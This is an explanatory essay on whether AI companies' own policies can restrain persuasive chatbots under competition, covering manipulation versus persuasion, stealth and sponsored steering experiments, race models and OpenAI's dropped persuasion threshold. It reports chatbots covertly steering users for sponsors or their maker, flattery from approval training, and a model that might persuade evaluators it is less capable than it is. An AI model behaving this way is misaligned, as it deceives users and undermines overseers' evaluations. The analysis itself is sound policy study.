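# Can AI Companies Restrain Persuasive AI by Their Own Policies While They Compete?

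## The question and the terms needed to follow it

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, give advice and help people shop. In experiments, they also change what people believe and which products they choose. The companies that build them have to decide what to do with that ability. Suppose one company finds, in tests before a launch, that its new model changes minds or sells products better than any rival's. It could use the ability itself, for instance to talk subscribers out of cancelling or to persuade users to support a law it favours. It could sell the ability to advertisers or political campaigns. It could limit the ability, for example by allowing persuasion to quit smoking but blocking persuasion about elections. Or it could withhold the model, knowing that a competitor may release a similar one next month.

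AI companies have a financial incentive to use and sell persuasive AI. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) notes that models are expensive to train and run and that usage keeps outpacing revenue. It cites industry forecasts of up to $1 trillion in US retail revenue from AI shopping agents by 2030. In the paper's experiment, a chatbot instructed to promote certain books got people to pick those books nearly three times as often as a conventional search page did. A company that turns down such business while its rivals take it gives up revenue, and perhaps its position in the market. Can its own written policy restrain it under those conditions? Answering that question requires defining a few terms that people often use loosely.

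### Persuasion, manipulation and steering

Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons they can inspect. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) contrasts a chatbot that supplies facts for a sound healthcare decision with one that uses fear to push a user into a harmful one. If a user asks whether to take a daily supplement, for example, a chatbot can persuade without manipulating by explaining what the trials found, whom the supplement helped and what it costs, even if it then recommends the supplement. It manipulates the user if it instead warns that people who hesitate always regret it once they are diagnosed.

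Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for fair influence. The broader sense, which covers both fair and unfair influence, comes from El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. It suits the evidence better because tests that measure how far opinions move don't separate the two. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues define manipulative output as likely to change what people believe, prefer or do by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, and likely to degrade their decision-making in the process. Rational persuasion aims at the same changes with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". For example, a fitness coach may cite good medical evidence and shame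 a client's body in the same session.

Philosophers have not agreed on how to define manipulation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews the main attempts and finds problems with each. If manipulation must bypass reason by staying hidden, nagging and guilt trips do not qualify, because the target can hardly miss them. If all non-rational influence is manipulation, graphic warnings about smoking are manipulative. Neither trickery nor pressure works as a complete definition, because the first leaves out peer pressure and the second leaves out misdirection. Some philosophers conclude that no definition will cover every case.

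A chatbot that gives only true information may still manipulate people through its choice of which facts to present. Simon reports that models which packed more facts into their answers were better at persuading people, so one of the most effective known techniques is close to the disputed boundary between persuasion and manipulation. A company that bans "manipulation" must therefore still decide which selections of true facts are acceptable.

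Steering is easier to define because it depends on who benefits. A chatbot steers when it favours an outcome that serves its provider or a paying third party, whether or not anyone tells the user. A chatbot that recommends a sponsor's book, describes it accurately and labels it "Sponsored" is steering without deceiving anybody. A chatbot that plays down bad news about its own maker is also steering, though no sponsor is involved. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) looks for this second behaviour.

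In stealth persuasion, a chatbot follows instructions to steer users on a topic without telling them it has those instructions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built such a chatbot for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. When a conversation offered a natural opening, it argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to everyone.

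### Where a provider can hold back

A provider, meaning a company that develops a model and offers it to users or other businesses, can exercise restraint at six points.

1. Post-training is the training done after a model has learned to predict text, and it shapes how the model behaves in conversation. In a study of more than 42,000 UK participants that Simon describes, post-training for persuasion mattered more than the size of the model. Restraint here means leaving that training out. It also means care with ordinary user feedback: *Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum essay from the period of GPT-3, warned that training on naive customer approval produces systems that tell people what they want to hear, even if nobody set out to build a persuader. The essay also estimated that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute practice chats with people paid $20 an hour. For a large developer,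 cost is not much of an obstacle.

2. Rules for model behaviour set out how the model should act. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for this. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the rules include avoiding "steering users with an agenda". They also rank instructions, with OpenAI's first, then those of the businesses that build on the model, then the user's, and businesses and users can override most of the guidelines. How much a rule against steering binds depends on whether it is one of those defaults or one of the fixed limits.

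3. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the provider or a business customer gives the model before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Changing it requires no retraining. When Salvi and colleagues had a chatbot show sponsored books first but describe them neutrally, 26.8% of participants chose one. With the same shopping page and the same set of models, an instruction to push those books raised the share to 61.2%.

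4. Usage policies tell business customers and users what they may do with the model. El-Sayed and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies' policies concentrated on harmful results, such as encouraging self-harm. Such a policy can miss a manipulative sales pitch that does no obvious injury.

5. Release decisions cover whether to launch a model at all, to whom, and with which features.

6. The choice of revenue comes down mainly to subscriptions or advertising. Advertising brings a paying third party into the conversation. Subscriptions avoid that, though they leave the provider with a reason to keep users attached. Major companies are already experimenting with sponsored content in chat, Salvi and colleagues note, after earlier describing chat advertising as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort".

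### Capability, tendency and permission

A company that holds back at one of these points may not hold back at the others. It also helps to separate what a model can do, what it tends to do unprompted, and what its provider permits. In the EU's voluntary code for the most advanced general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists the capability to manipulate, persuade or deceive, the tendency to use such capabilities harmfully, and release strategies under separate headings. Some experimental evidence also supports the separation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it changed minds.

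People who confuse the three misread both laboratory results and ordinary use. A test in which researchers tell a model to persuade is weak evidence about what ordinary users encounter, and a clean record in ordinary use is equally weak evidence about what the same model would do under a different system prompt, as the jump from 26.8% to 61.2% shows.

What a company permits may also differ from what its model does. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, a document the company uses in training, admits that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". This gap makes blame harder to assign. If an audit finds that a model tends to favour its maker, someone would still have to establish whether anybody at the company asked for that.

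### Two kinds of trust

Users need to be able to trust that a provider is not steering them, but they may give that trust for poor reasons. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) argues that design features create trust by exploiting human habits of mind, and compares the chatbot to a trained salesperson. Familiarity also seems to increase trust. Velez and colleagues had participants use their assistant for four weeks before any stealth persuasion began, and average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

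Customers who trust an assistant may stay with it, which gives its provider a reason to behave well. They may also be more receptive to whatever it recommends, which gives the provider a reason to behave badly. Market discipline is the restraint that comes from fear of losing customers who notice bad conduct, so it can only restrain conduct that customers notice.

The other kind of trust is each provider's confidence that its competitors will hold back too. A company might be willing to keep advertising out of its chatbot as long as its rivals do the same, but start selling ads if it suspects that one of them is about to. This can happen without bad intentions on either side if neither company can check what the other is doing.

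Either kind of trust can fail without the other failing. Users may keep trusting a provider that is steering them, and two providers that both behave honestly may still suspect each other. The two kinds of trust also require different evidence. A user needs something understandable at a glance, while a competitor may want to run its own tests.

### How to read an effect size

Persuasion experiments report their results in several units, and the same result can look large in one and small in another. Velez and colleagues report one result in three units. They compared eight weeks of stealth persuasion about basic income with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the participant's view. The third row of the table converts their figures from a five-point scale to a 0 to 100 scale.

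| Unit | One open conversation | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations (SDs) | 0.36 | 0.034 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Points on a 0 to 100 scale | about 12 | about 1 |
| Percentage points in a yes-or-no vote | 21 | 1 |

An SD measures how much people ordinarily differ on a scale. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 SD moves someone from the middle of the population to about the 64th percentile, while a shift of 0.034 SD moves them to about the 51st.

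On a 0 to 100 scale, an effect in points is the change in the average answer. The UK study that Simon describes found a shift of around 10 points, which Simon likens to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine. A figure in points is hard to interpret without its scale. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling participants about a chatbot's persuasive purpose cut its persuasive effect by 6.83 points. It also raised their ratings of how manipulative the conversation was by 0.62 on a seven-point scale, or about a tenth of the range.

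Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. In the book experiment, 61.2% of participants chose a sponsored title after talking to the promoting chatbot, compared with 22.4% of those who used the search page. News reports could describe this difference as either a gap of 38.8 percentage points or a relative increase of 173%.

For the vote in the table, Velez and colleagues counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes and neutral or opposed answers as a no. With a cut-off like this, a moderate average shift can produce a large swing in votes if many people start just below it. The swing can also be hard to measure. The 1-point stealth estimate has a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on votes could be zero.

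Comparisons between studies also depend on who is included in the average and when attitudes are measured. The 0.034 SD average includes the 40% of the stealth group for whom basic income never came up. Even if the whole effect fell on the other 60%, it would be only about 0.06 SD among them. In a side experiment by the same researchers, a chatbot's favourable account of social media moved attitudes by 0.168 SD at first, and the effect was 0.101 SD three weeks later.

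### When a policy holds

A company's policy holds if it forbids something profitable, if the company follows it when that is costly, and if outsiders can tell.

The first condition excludes promises that give up little influence. On present evidence, a pledge never to slip political arguments into ordinary conversations is one of these, since eight weeks of such arguments barely changed anyone's views. Pledges to keep sponsored products out of recommendations are a better test of restraint because they give up a great deal of influence. The comparison is rough, though, because Salvi and colleagues measured which book people picked when they had come to pick a book, and that choice is much easier to influence than a political attitude.

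The second condition is about timing. Outsiders learn the most about a rule when a rival gains users with a more ingratiating model, or when revenue falls short of the cost of computing. They learn very little from compliance during a quiet year. If a company rewrites its rule under competitive or financial pressure, the rule has not held, even if the company never technically broke it.

Outsiders will struggle to tell whether a company follows its own rules, because, as Salvi and colleagues note, these systems are hard to audit without access to their objectives, constraints and logs. Researchers can at least compare what a model does with a published behaviour rule, but not with a system prompt that only the company can read. Even if a company kept a private promise perfectly, its users and competitors would have no reason to rely on it.

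## What economic theory predicts about competition and restraint

Two companies, A and B, offer similar chatbots to the same users. Each must decide whether its chatbot will steer people towards products that earn the company a commission. A's profit depends on both companies' choices. The profits in this table are illustrative, in arbitrary units.

| | B restrains | B steers |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 13 |
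| **A steers** | A earns 13, B earns 6 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

If only one company steers its users, it collects commissions on top of its subscriptions and can spend the money on a better product, which draws users away from its rival. If both steer, neither gains an advantage over the other, and some users stop using chatbots altogether.

If B restrains, A earns 13 by steering and 10 by restraining. If B steers, A earns 7 by steering and 6 by restraining. A earns more by steering in both cases, so A steers. B faces the same payoffs and also steers, so each earns 7 when both could have earned 10 by restraining. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise from B to restrain would not help, because A earns 3 more by steering even if it is certain that B will keep its word.

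### When getting caught is costly

Now suppose that steering comes to light with probability p, and that a company caught steering loses 10 through fines and cancelled subscriptions. Steering against a restrained rival then earns 13 − 10p on average, which beats 10 only if p is below 0.3. Steering against a rival that also steers earns 7 − 10p, which beats 6 only if p is below 0.1. That gives three outcomes:

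- If p is below 0.1, both companies steer.
- If p is between 0.1 and 0.3, only one steers. Each company does best by doing the opposite of its rival. At p = 0.2 the company that steers expects 11 and the other gets 6, so both want to be the one that steers, and nothing in the numbers settles which of them it will be.
- If p is above 0.3, both restrain, and they need no agreement to do so.

The size of the penalty matters as much as the chance of incurring it. Both companies restrain themselves when p, the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty exceeds 3. If the penalty is 100, a chance of just over 3% is enough. If the penalty is 2, even certain detection would not stop them.

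This example assumes that the companies are identical, care only about expected profit, and choose once, at the same time, whether to steer. It also assumes that p is the same whether one company steers or both do, and that users who leave a disgraced company don't move to its rival.

Real companies make this choice repeatedly, which gives them another reason to hold back. Suppose users never notice steering, but each company would respond to a rival's steering by steering in every later quarter. If the rival always notices, a company that steers first gains 3 now and loses 3 in each later quarter, so restraint pays as long as the company values next quarter's profit at least half as much as this quarter's. If the rival has only a one-in-ten chance of noticing a quarter's steering, the company must value next quarter's profit at least 91% as much as this quarter's for restraint to pay. A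 company that is short of cash may not value future profit that highly.

### Models of AI races

Economists and philosophers have built more detailed models of AI companies under competitive pressure. These models concern accidents with powerful AI, so their conclusions need some checking before being applied to persuasion.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

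In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e times the team's safety level. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which are one in n when n teams are equally placed. The two effects balance when the safety level equals μ/(e × n). If that figure is above 1, teams choose complete safety.

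With μ = 1, two teams that mind losing as much as they mind a disaster (e = 1) both choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%. If the two teams mind losing only half as much, they take full precautions and the risk disappears. If the original two teams know each other's capabilities, and so know who is ahead and by how much, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay in front.

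Armstrong and his co-authors favour policies that reduce enmity or the number of teams, such as sharing discoveries, joint projects and mergers. They would also direct research towards approaches in which cutting corners brings little advantage. Their advice on information depends on the situation, and they warn that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

Competition over persuasion differs from this race in two ways. First, it doesn't end, since companies compete for subscribers month after month. Second, a careless winner in the model destroys its own prize, and teams take precautions only because a disaster would hurt them too. A company that talks its users into poor purchases may keep the money, so it has less reason to be careful.

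The result about knowledge carries over in part, because it concerns what rivals are able to do. If companies published scores from persuasion tests, a company that learned it was falling behind might train its next model to persuade. The result does not cover published audits of how models behave towards users, which a company needs to check that its rivals are keeping their promises.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share of those resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

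When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing to build AGI even though each expects that reaching it would do the firm more harm than good. Dziuda's explanation, in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

In this model, policies that can help include mergers, limits on resources, a cautious public project, and ways for firms to make binding commitments. But limits on resources can backfire when there are few firms, because firms with more resources spend some of them on safety, which can make AGI safer.

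The result about commitments is the most relevant to company policy. According to the University of Chicago account, if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. That is more hopeful than the payoff table, in which B's restraint makes steering more tempting for A, because steering earns A an extra 3 if B is restrained but only an extra 1 if B steers.

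The two models lead to different predictions because the companies in them compete for different things. When companies race to be first, a slower rival reduces the pressure on all of them to hurry, but when they compete for advertising, rivals can take the money that one company turns down. A pledge to refuse advertising therefore seems closer to the situation in the payoff table, unless it attracts so many users that rivals have to match it.

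Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that each have a new AI product that may be unsafe. Each firm can launch now or spend a period testing first. A safe product makes a profit. An unsafe product does damage, and the firm pays some liability for it and then withdraws the product. A firm that launches a safe product before its rival keeps more than half the market when the rival enters.

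In the simplest case, testing reveals every fault. If an untested launch loses money on average, the two firms together do best by waiting. Whether they do wait depends on how much of the market the first mover keeps. Suppose each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe, liability equals the profit from a safe product, the correlation between the two products' risks is 0.5, and both periods count equally. An untested launch then loses 0.10 on average, where 1 is the profit from serving the whole market for one period. Choi and colleagues' formula gives these results:

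| Share the first mover keeps | Gain from going first | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.13 | Both launch untested |
| 70% | 0.07 | Both wait, or both launch because each expects the other to |
| 60% | 0.03 | Both wait |

Choi and colleagues attribute the early launches in the middle row to fear of missing out. Neither firm would launch early if it were sure the other would wait. A credible policy of testing first could help here by removing each firm's reason to rush, but it would make no difference in the top row.

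Firms in the model can also be too cautious. When tests are poor and the products are similar, each firm may wait to learn from the other's launch whether the technology is safe.

Choi and colleagues would first set a firm's liability at the total harm divided by 1 + C, where C is the benefit to consumers from a safe product as a multiple of the firm's profit. If the harm is 12 and consumers gain twice what the firm does, the firm should pay 4. Making it pay all 12 would make it too cautious, because it receives only a third of the benefit from a safe product. They would then shrink the first mover's advantage, for example through public support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Where that isn't enough, they see a case for direct regulation such as the EU's AI Act.

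Liability works in this model because everyone learns after one period whether a product was unsafe, but steering may never be discovered. If courts discovered one case in ten, the payment in that case would have to be 40 instead of 4 to have the same effect on the company's decision.

### Conditions for cooperation

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five conditions that make companies more likely to develop AI responsibly on the understanding that others will too. Each condition corresponds to part of the payoff example.

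| Condition | What it means | Change in the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the others to cooperate | A thinks B is more likely to restrain |
| Shared upside | Everyone gains a lot if all cooperate | The 10s rise |
| Low exposure | A company loses little if it cooperates and others don't | The 6 rises |
| Low advantage | A company gains little by exploiting others' cooperation | The 13 falls |
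| Shared downside | Everyone loses a lot if nobody cooperates | The 7s fall |

Trust makes no difference in the original example, because A does better by steering whatever it believes about B. Trust starts to matter once the advantage from steering alone is small. If the 13 for steering alone falls to 9, A does best by copying B, so the companies can settle into restraint or into steering. A should then restrain if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that B will. The other conditions reduce the trust A needs. Raising the 10s to 11, raising the 6 to 6.5 or cutting the 7s to 6.5 would each lower the required chance from 50% to about 33%.

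The strategies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* include correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development and working together on shared research and engineering problems. In its summary of the conditions, OpenAI gives as an example of a shared upside Risk Salon, which hosts events where people who work on fraud, risk and compliance at different companies can talk openly. Such events may help companies trust one another, but they do little to reduce what a company earns by steering users when its competitors don't. The paper leaves open what part governments and courts should play, particularly when the companies are in different countries.

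### How competition could protect users

Competition may also restrain persuaders, because a rival can reveal a fact that one adviser hides. Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Competition in Persuasion* (2016) examines when competition has this effect. In its model, several persuaders commit in advance to rules about what information they will reveal. The person they want to influence knows the rules and draws the correct conclusions from what she hears.

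As *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes, full disclosure by two persuaders is stable because neither can keep the listener uninformed by going quiet while the other reveals everything. Silence can also be stable if every persuader prefers an uninformed listener. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition for competition to be safe is that each persuader, acting alone, can add any further information to what the others reveal. Under that condition, competition never leaves the listener with less information than collusion would.

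Chatbot companies roughly meet this condition for public facts, such as a product's test results, but not for a rival's system prompt or the terms of its sponsorship deals, which only the rival can reveal.

Collina and colleagues extend the idea to conversations with several AI models, none of which shares the user's goals. Their central assumption is *approximate market alignment*. Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of taking action a when the facts are y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be the value of the same outcome to provider i. The market is approximately aligned if there are weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every set of facts

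|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

Some weighted average of the providers' goals matches the user's goals, apart from a fixed offset and an error of at most ε. The user doesn't need to know the weights. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor consults several medical chatbots, each of which favours good treatment but also one manufacturer's drugs. If every relevant manufacturer has a chatbot, the biases cancel out and the average of the chatbots' goals matches the doctor's own.

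Under this assumption, the user does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned model. The proof starts from a situation in which no provider can gain by changing its model, even to the one that would be best for the user. The weighted average of the providers' gains from that switch is therefore zero or less. That average is close to the user's own gain from the switch, so she could gain little from it.

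The result holds if the user could learn from a perfectly aligned model which action is best for her. It also holds without that condition if the user evaluates every model and then picks the single best one.

The paper's experiments test whether suitable weights exist. In one, a language model rated films under 100 differently worded prompts, and the researchers compared the results with average human ratings. The best weighted average had an error 71% lower than the best single set. The ratings differed because of the prompts, and the experiment didn't involve selling anything.

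#### What happens if all providers share a bias

The assumption fails if every provider gains from the same thing. For example, a product might suit 60 of every 100 shoppers. A shopper gains 3 by buying it if it suits her, loses 3 if it doesn't, and gets 0 by not buying. With no advice she buys it, because it is more likely than not to suit her, and gains 0.6 on average. With honest advice she would buy it only if it suits her, and would gain 1.8 on average.

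If every provider cares about the shopper's welfare but also receives 4 whenever she buys, any weighted average of the providers' goals includes that same 4. The constant c can offset at most half of it, which leaves ε at 2. The theorem then guarantees the shopper only a payoff of at least 1.8 − 4, or −2.2, which is less than she can get by ignoring all advice.

The guarantee is weak, and competition can also fail to help the shopper. When the product doesn't suit her, a provider still values a sale at −3 + 4 = 1 and no sale at 0, so it would rather keep quiet. If all the providers keep quiet, none gains by speaking up, and adding a hundred more with the same commission changes nothing. Adding one that takes no commission would solve the problem. Putting all the weight on that provider brings ε down to zero, so the shopper again gets nearly everything that a perfectly aligned model could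 give her.

The medical example has a milder version of this problem. Rival manufacturers' biases cancel out when the question is which drug to prescribe, but not when the best treatment is no drug, since no manufacturer is paying a chatbot to recommend that.

The model leaves out one force that favours honesty. Its providers benefit from what a user does even if she chose another chatbot, whereas real companies earn money mostly from their own users. Suppose two companies each serve 50 of 100 shoppers and earn only a $4 commission per sale. If both keep quiet about the product's drawbacks, all 100 shoppers buy and each company makes $200. If one company becomes honest, only 60% of its users buy, and it makes $120. If its honesty attracts all 100 shoppers, it makes $240. It earns more than it did by keeping quiet if at least 34 of its rival's 50 users switch. Competition can therefore remove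 a shared bias, but only if most users can tell which adviser is better and switch to it.

#### When an adviser expects a second opinion

The user in these models also knows how each chatbot behaves and corrects for it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) instead models a person who takes advice at face value and averages it with her own first guess, giving more weight to sources she trusts more. Her adviser wants her to settle on a particular figure, knows that she may consult a personal AI, and can predict what the AI will tell her.

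The adviser's best strategy is to exaggerate in the opposite direction from the AI. Suppose the adviser wants her to settle on 100, which is also her first guess, and her AI will recommend 80. She trusts the adviser as much as her own judgment and the AI twice as much, and she consults the AI half the time. According to Liu and Sinchaisri's formula, the adviser should then recommend 108. She ends up at 92 if she consults the AI and at 104 if she doesn't, which is higher than the adviser wanted.

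If she always consults the AI, the adviser recommends 140 and she ends up at 100. A second opinion doesn't protect her if her adviser can predict both the opinion and her decision to seek it.

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting game with 69 participants, who made a first estimate, received advice from one or more sources and then gave a final answer. When participants saw recommendations from two AI systems, they used both but still gave their own first estimate about a third of the weight. When getting the personal AI's advice took an extra step, some participants didn't try to get it and others tried but failed.

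The researchers also tested a simple form of exaggeration, in which one source adjusted its advice to offset the other's error. This made people's final forecasts more accurate on average, but a company could use the same method to push people towards a sponsor's product. The game was small and involved forecasts about running a city, so it is weak evidence of how people weigh advice when they shop or vote. It does suggest that people average advice roughly as the model assumes, which makes them easier to steer than the ideal user in Collina and colleagues' theory.

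### What the predictions depend on

Whether competition weakens restraint or supports it depends largely on three facts about the market.

One factor is how often steering is discovered, and by whom. A user who notices can leave, a regulator can impose a fine, and a competitor can expose the practice or copy it. Their chances of discovering it may differ greatly. A regulator with access to a company's records could find a sponsorship instruction that no user would suspect from the conversation alone.

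It also matters how many users switch once they discover that their assistant is steering them. Choi and colleagues point out that an assistant that has learned someone's preferences and habits becomes hard to leave. This strengthens the advantage of launching early and makes it harder for an honest company to win over a rival's customers. Letting users transfer their history to another chatbot would reduce both problems. Experiments that track users after they discover steering can show how much switching to expect.

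The last is how far the companies' incentives overlap. If some companies sell subscriptions and others sell advertising, users have a better chance of finding an adviser with no stake in the sale. A shopper who gets the same recommendation from three chatbots learns very little if all three companies earn a commission on the product. But even companies that earn their money in different ways can share a bias, such as the flattery that can come from training on customer approval.

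## What the companies' written policies promise

AI companies make promises about persuasion in safety frameworks, in rules for how their models behave, and in usage policies for customers. In a safety framework, a company publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers extra safeguards. A threshold for persuasion is potentially the most powerful of these promises, because it could stop a company from releasing a strongly persuasive model at all. OpenAI had a persuasion threshold for sixteen months before dropping it.

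### How OpenAI graded persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) tracked four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models that act autonomously, and persuasion. OpenAI graded persuasion by comparing a model's output with the human work it could replace. Strongly persuasive work, such as a polished podcast or a one-to-one conversation with a campaigner, usually takes people a lot of effort, but a model can produce anything within its ability at almost no cost.

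| Level | The model is as persuasive as | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are everywhere and have little impact |
| Medium | Typical human writing, such as a newspaper op-ed, or a conversation with an ordinary person | Like hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
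| Critical | Nobody: it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI promised to release a model only if it scored Medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and to continue developing it only if it scored High or lower. A High rating in any one category, including persuasion, would have blocked a release. The company also promised to test versions it had specially trained for misuse, and to repeat the tests whenever a model's effective computing power more than doubled. It described the levels as speculative.

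In its safety report on o1, a reasoning model released in full in December 2024, OpenAI rated the model Medium for persuasion. One test drew on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The model's replies were more persuasive than roughly 80 to 90% of the human ones.

OpenAI's old rule allowed the release of models graded Medium or lower, and the bar for High was far above Medium. To be graded High, a model had to match a "country-wide change agent", but OpenAI's definition gave no example of one, so a model could go from outdoing most Reddit users to outdoing professional campaigners and arguably still be graded Medium. OpenAI also expected Medium models to affect marketing and politics, and was prepared to release them anyway. The old rule therefore did little to restrain the kind of commercial persuasion that worked so well in the book experiment by Salvi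 and colleagues.

### Why OpenAI dropped the category

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which took effect in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also lists "research categories" for capabilities that don't yet qualify for tracking but could contribute to severe harm. Persuasion is on neither list.

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. It has not published an assessment of persuasion against each criterion. The right-hand column is an attempt at one, using the example of an AI-run campaign that swings a national election.

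| Criterion | What it requires | Would the campaign meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path to severe harm | Probably, if enough voters are open to changing their minds |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Doubtful, because tests measure opinions after a chat, not election results |
| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Hard to show, since a corrupted election has no obvious death toll or price |
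| Net new | Impossible with 2021 tools at that scale or cost, or for that actor | Arguable, mainly on cost |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or cannot undo | Arguable, since voters may wait years for another election |

OpenAI's stated reason is that the framework covers risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and persuasion doesn't fit the criteria. It adds that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and points to its support for state laws on labelling the origin of AI content. It also says it continues to study how persuasive its models are.

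The severity criterion almost automatically excludes commercial steering. If a chatbot cost each of 500 million users $20 a year in poor purchases, consumers would lose $10 billion a year, which is a very large loss but still far below the criterion's threshold of hundreds of billions.

#### The case against dropping it

Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who follows AI closely, gives the most detailed criticism in his review, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best things about the first version, because other companies' frameworks lacked it. He argues that a society-wide response might be enough for Medium persuasion, but not for a model that can talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest. A preparedness framework is meant to track such risks long before they arrive.

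Mowshowitz thinks the most likely technical reason for the exclusion is the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI's wording points at least as much to severity, but his objection is still a good one. Persuasion can prevent a remedy, because people who have been persuaded may no longer want to reverse what happened. A model at the Critical level could presumably convince its users that it was below that level.

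Goldman and Kahn (2025) gathered other reactions for Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, said the decision ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, or people under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrade a mistake given how persuasive the models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving risks lower priority just as their models approach them.

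#### The case for handling it elsewhere

An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, whom Goldman and Kahn quote anonymously, thought the change reasonable. The researcher said that persuasion is hard to test before release and vaguer than the risk of a chemical attack, and that terms of service can deal with malicious uses. OpenAI takes much the same position in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document written to satisfy EU and California law. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a risk, but OpenAI prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

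This argument has some merit, because how much a model persuades depends heavily on the topic, the audience and the instructions it receives, so a single score before launch may predict little. A capability threshold is also a poor tool against steering, which depends on what a company tells its model to do and who is paying.

But the difficulty of testing persuasion is a weak reason to drop it altogether. OpenAI created the research categories partly for capabilities that no one can yet measure rigorously. If persuasion could contribute to severe harm and the main problem is measurement, it belongs in those categories. The case for leaving it out has to rest on the claim that the harm would not be severe enough, which Mowshowitz disputes.

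Terms of service also don't address some of these risks, because they restrict users rather than the company. They can stop a political consultant from using ChatGPT to flood voters with messages, but they cannot stop OpenAI from steering its own users.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

Version 2 also has a competitor clause, meaning a passage that makes a company's commitments depend on what rival developers do. It applies if another company releases a model with High or Critical capability in a tracked category and doesn't use comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of the new version, gives four conditions:

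1. OpenAI rigorously confirms that the risk landscape has actually changed.
2. It publicly acknowledges that it is making an adjustment.
3. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The full framework adds that it will share information to support this claim.

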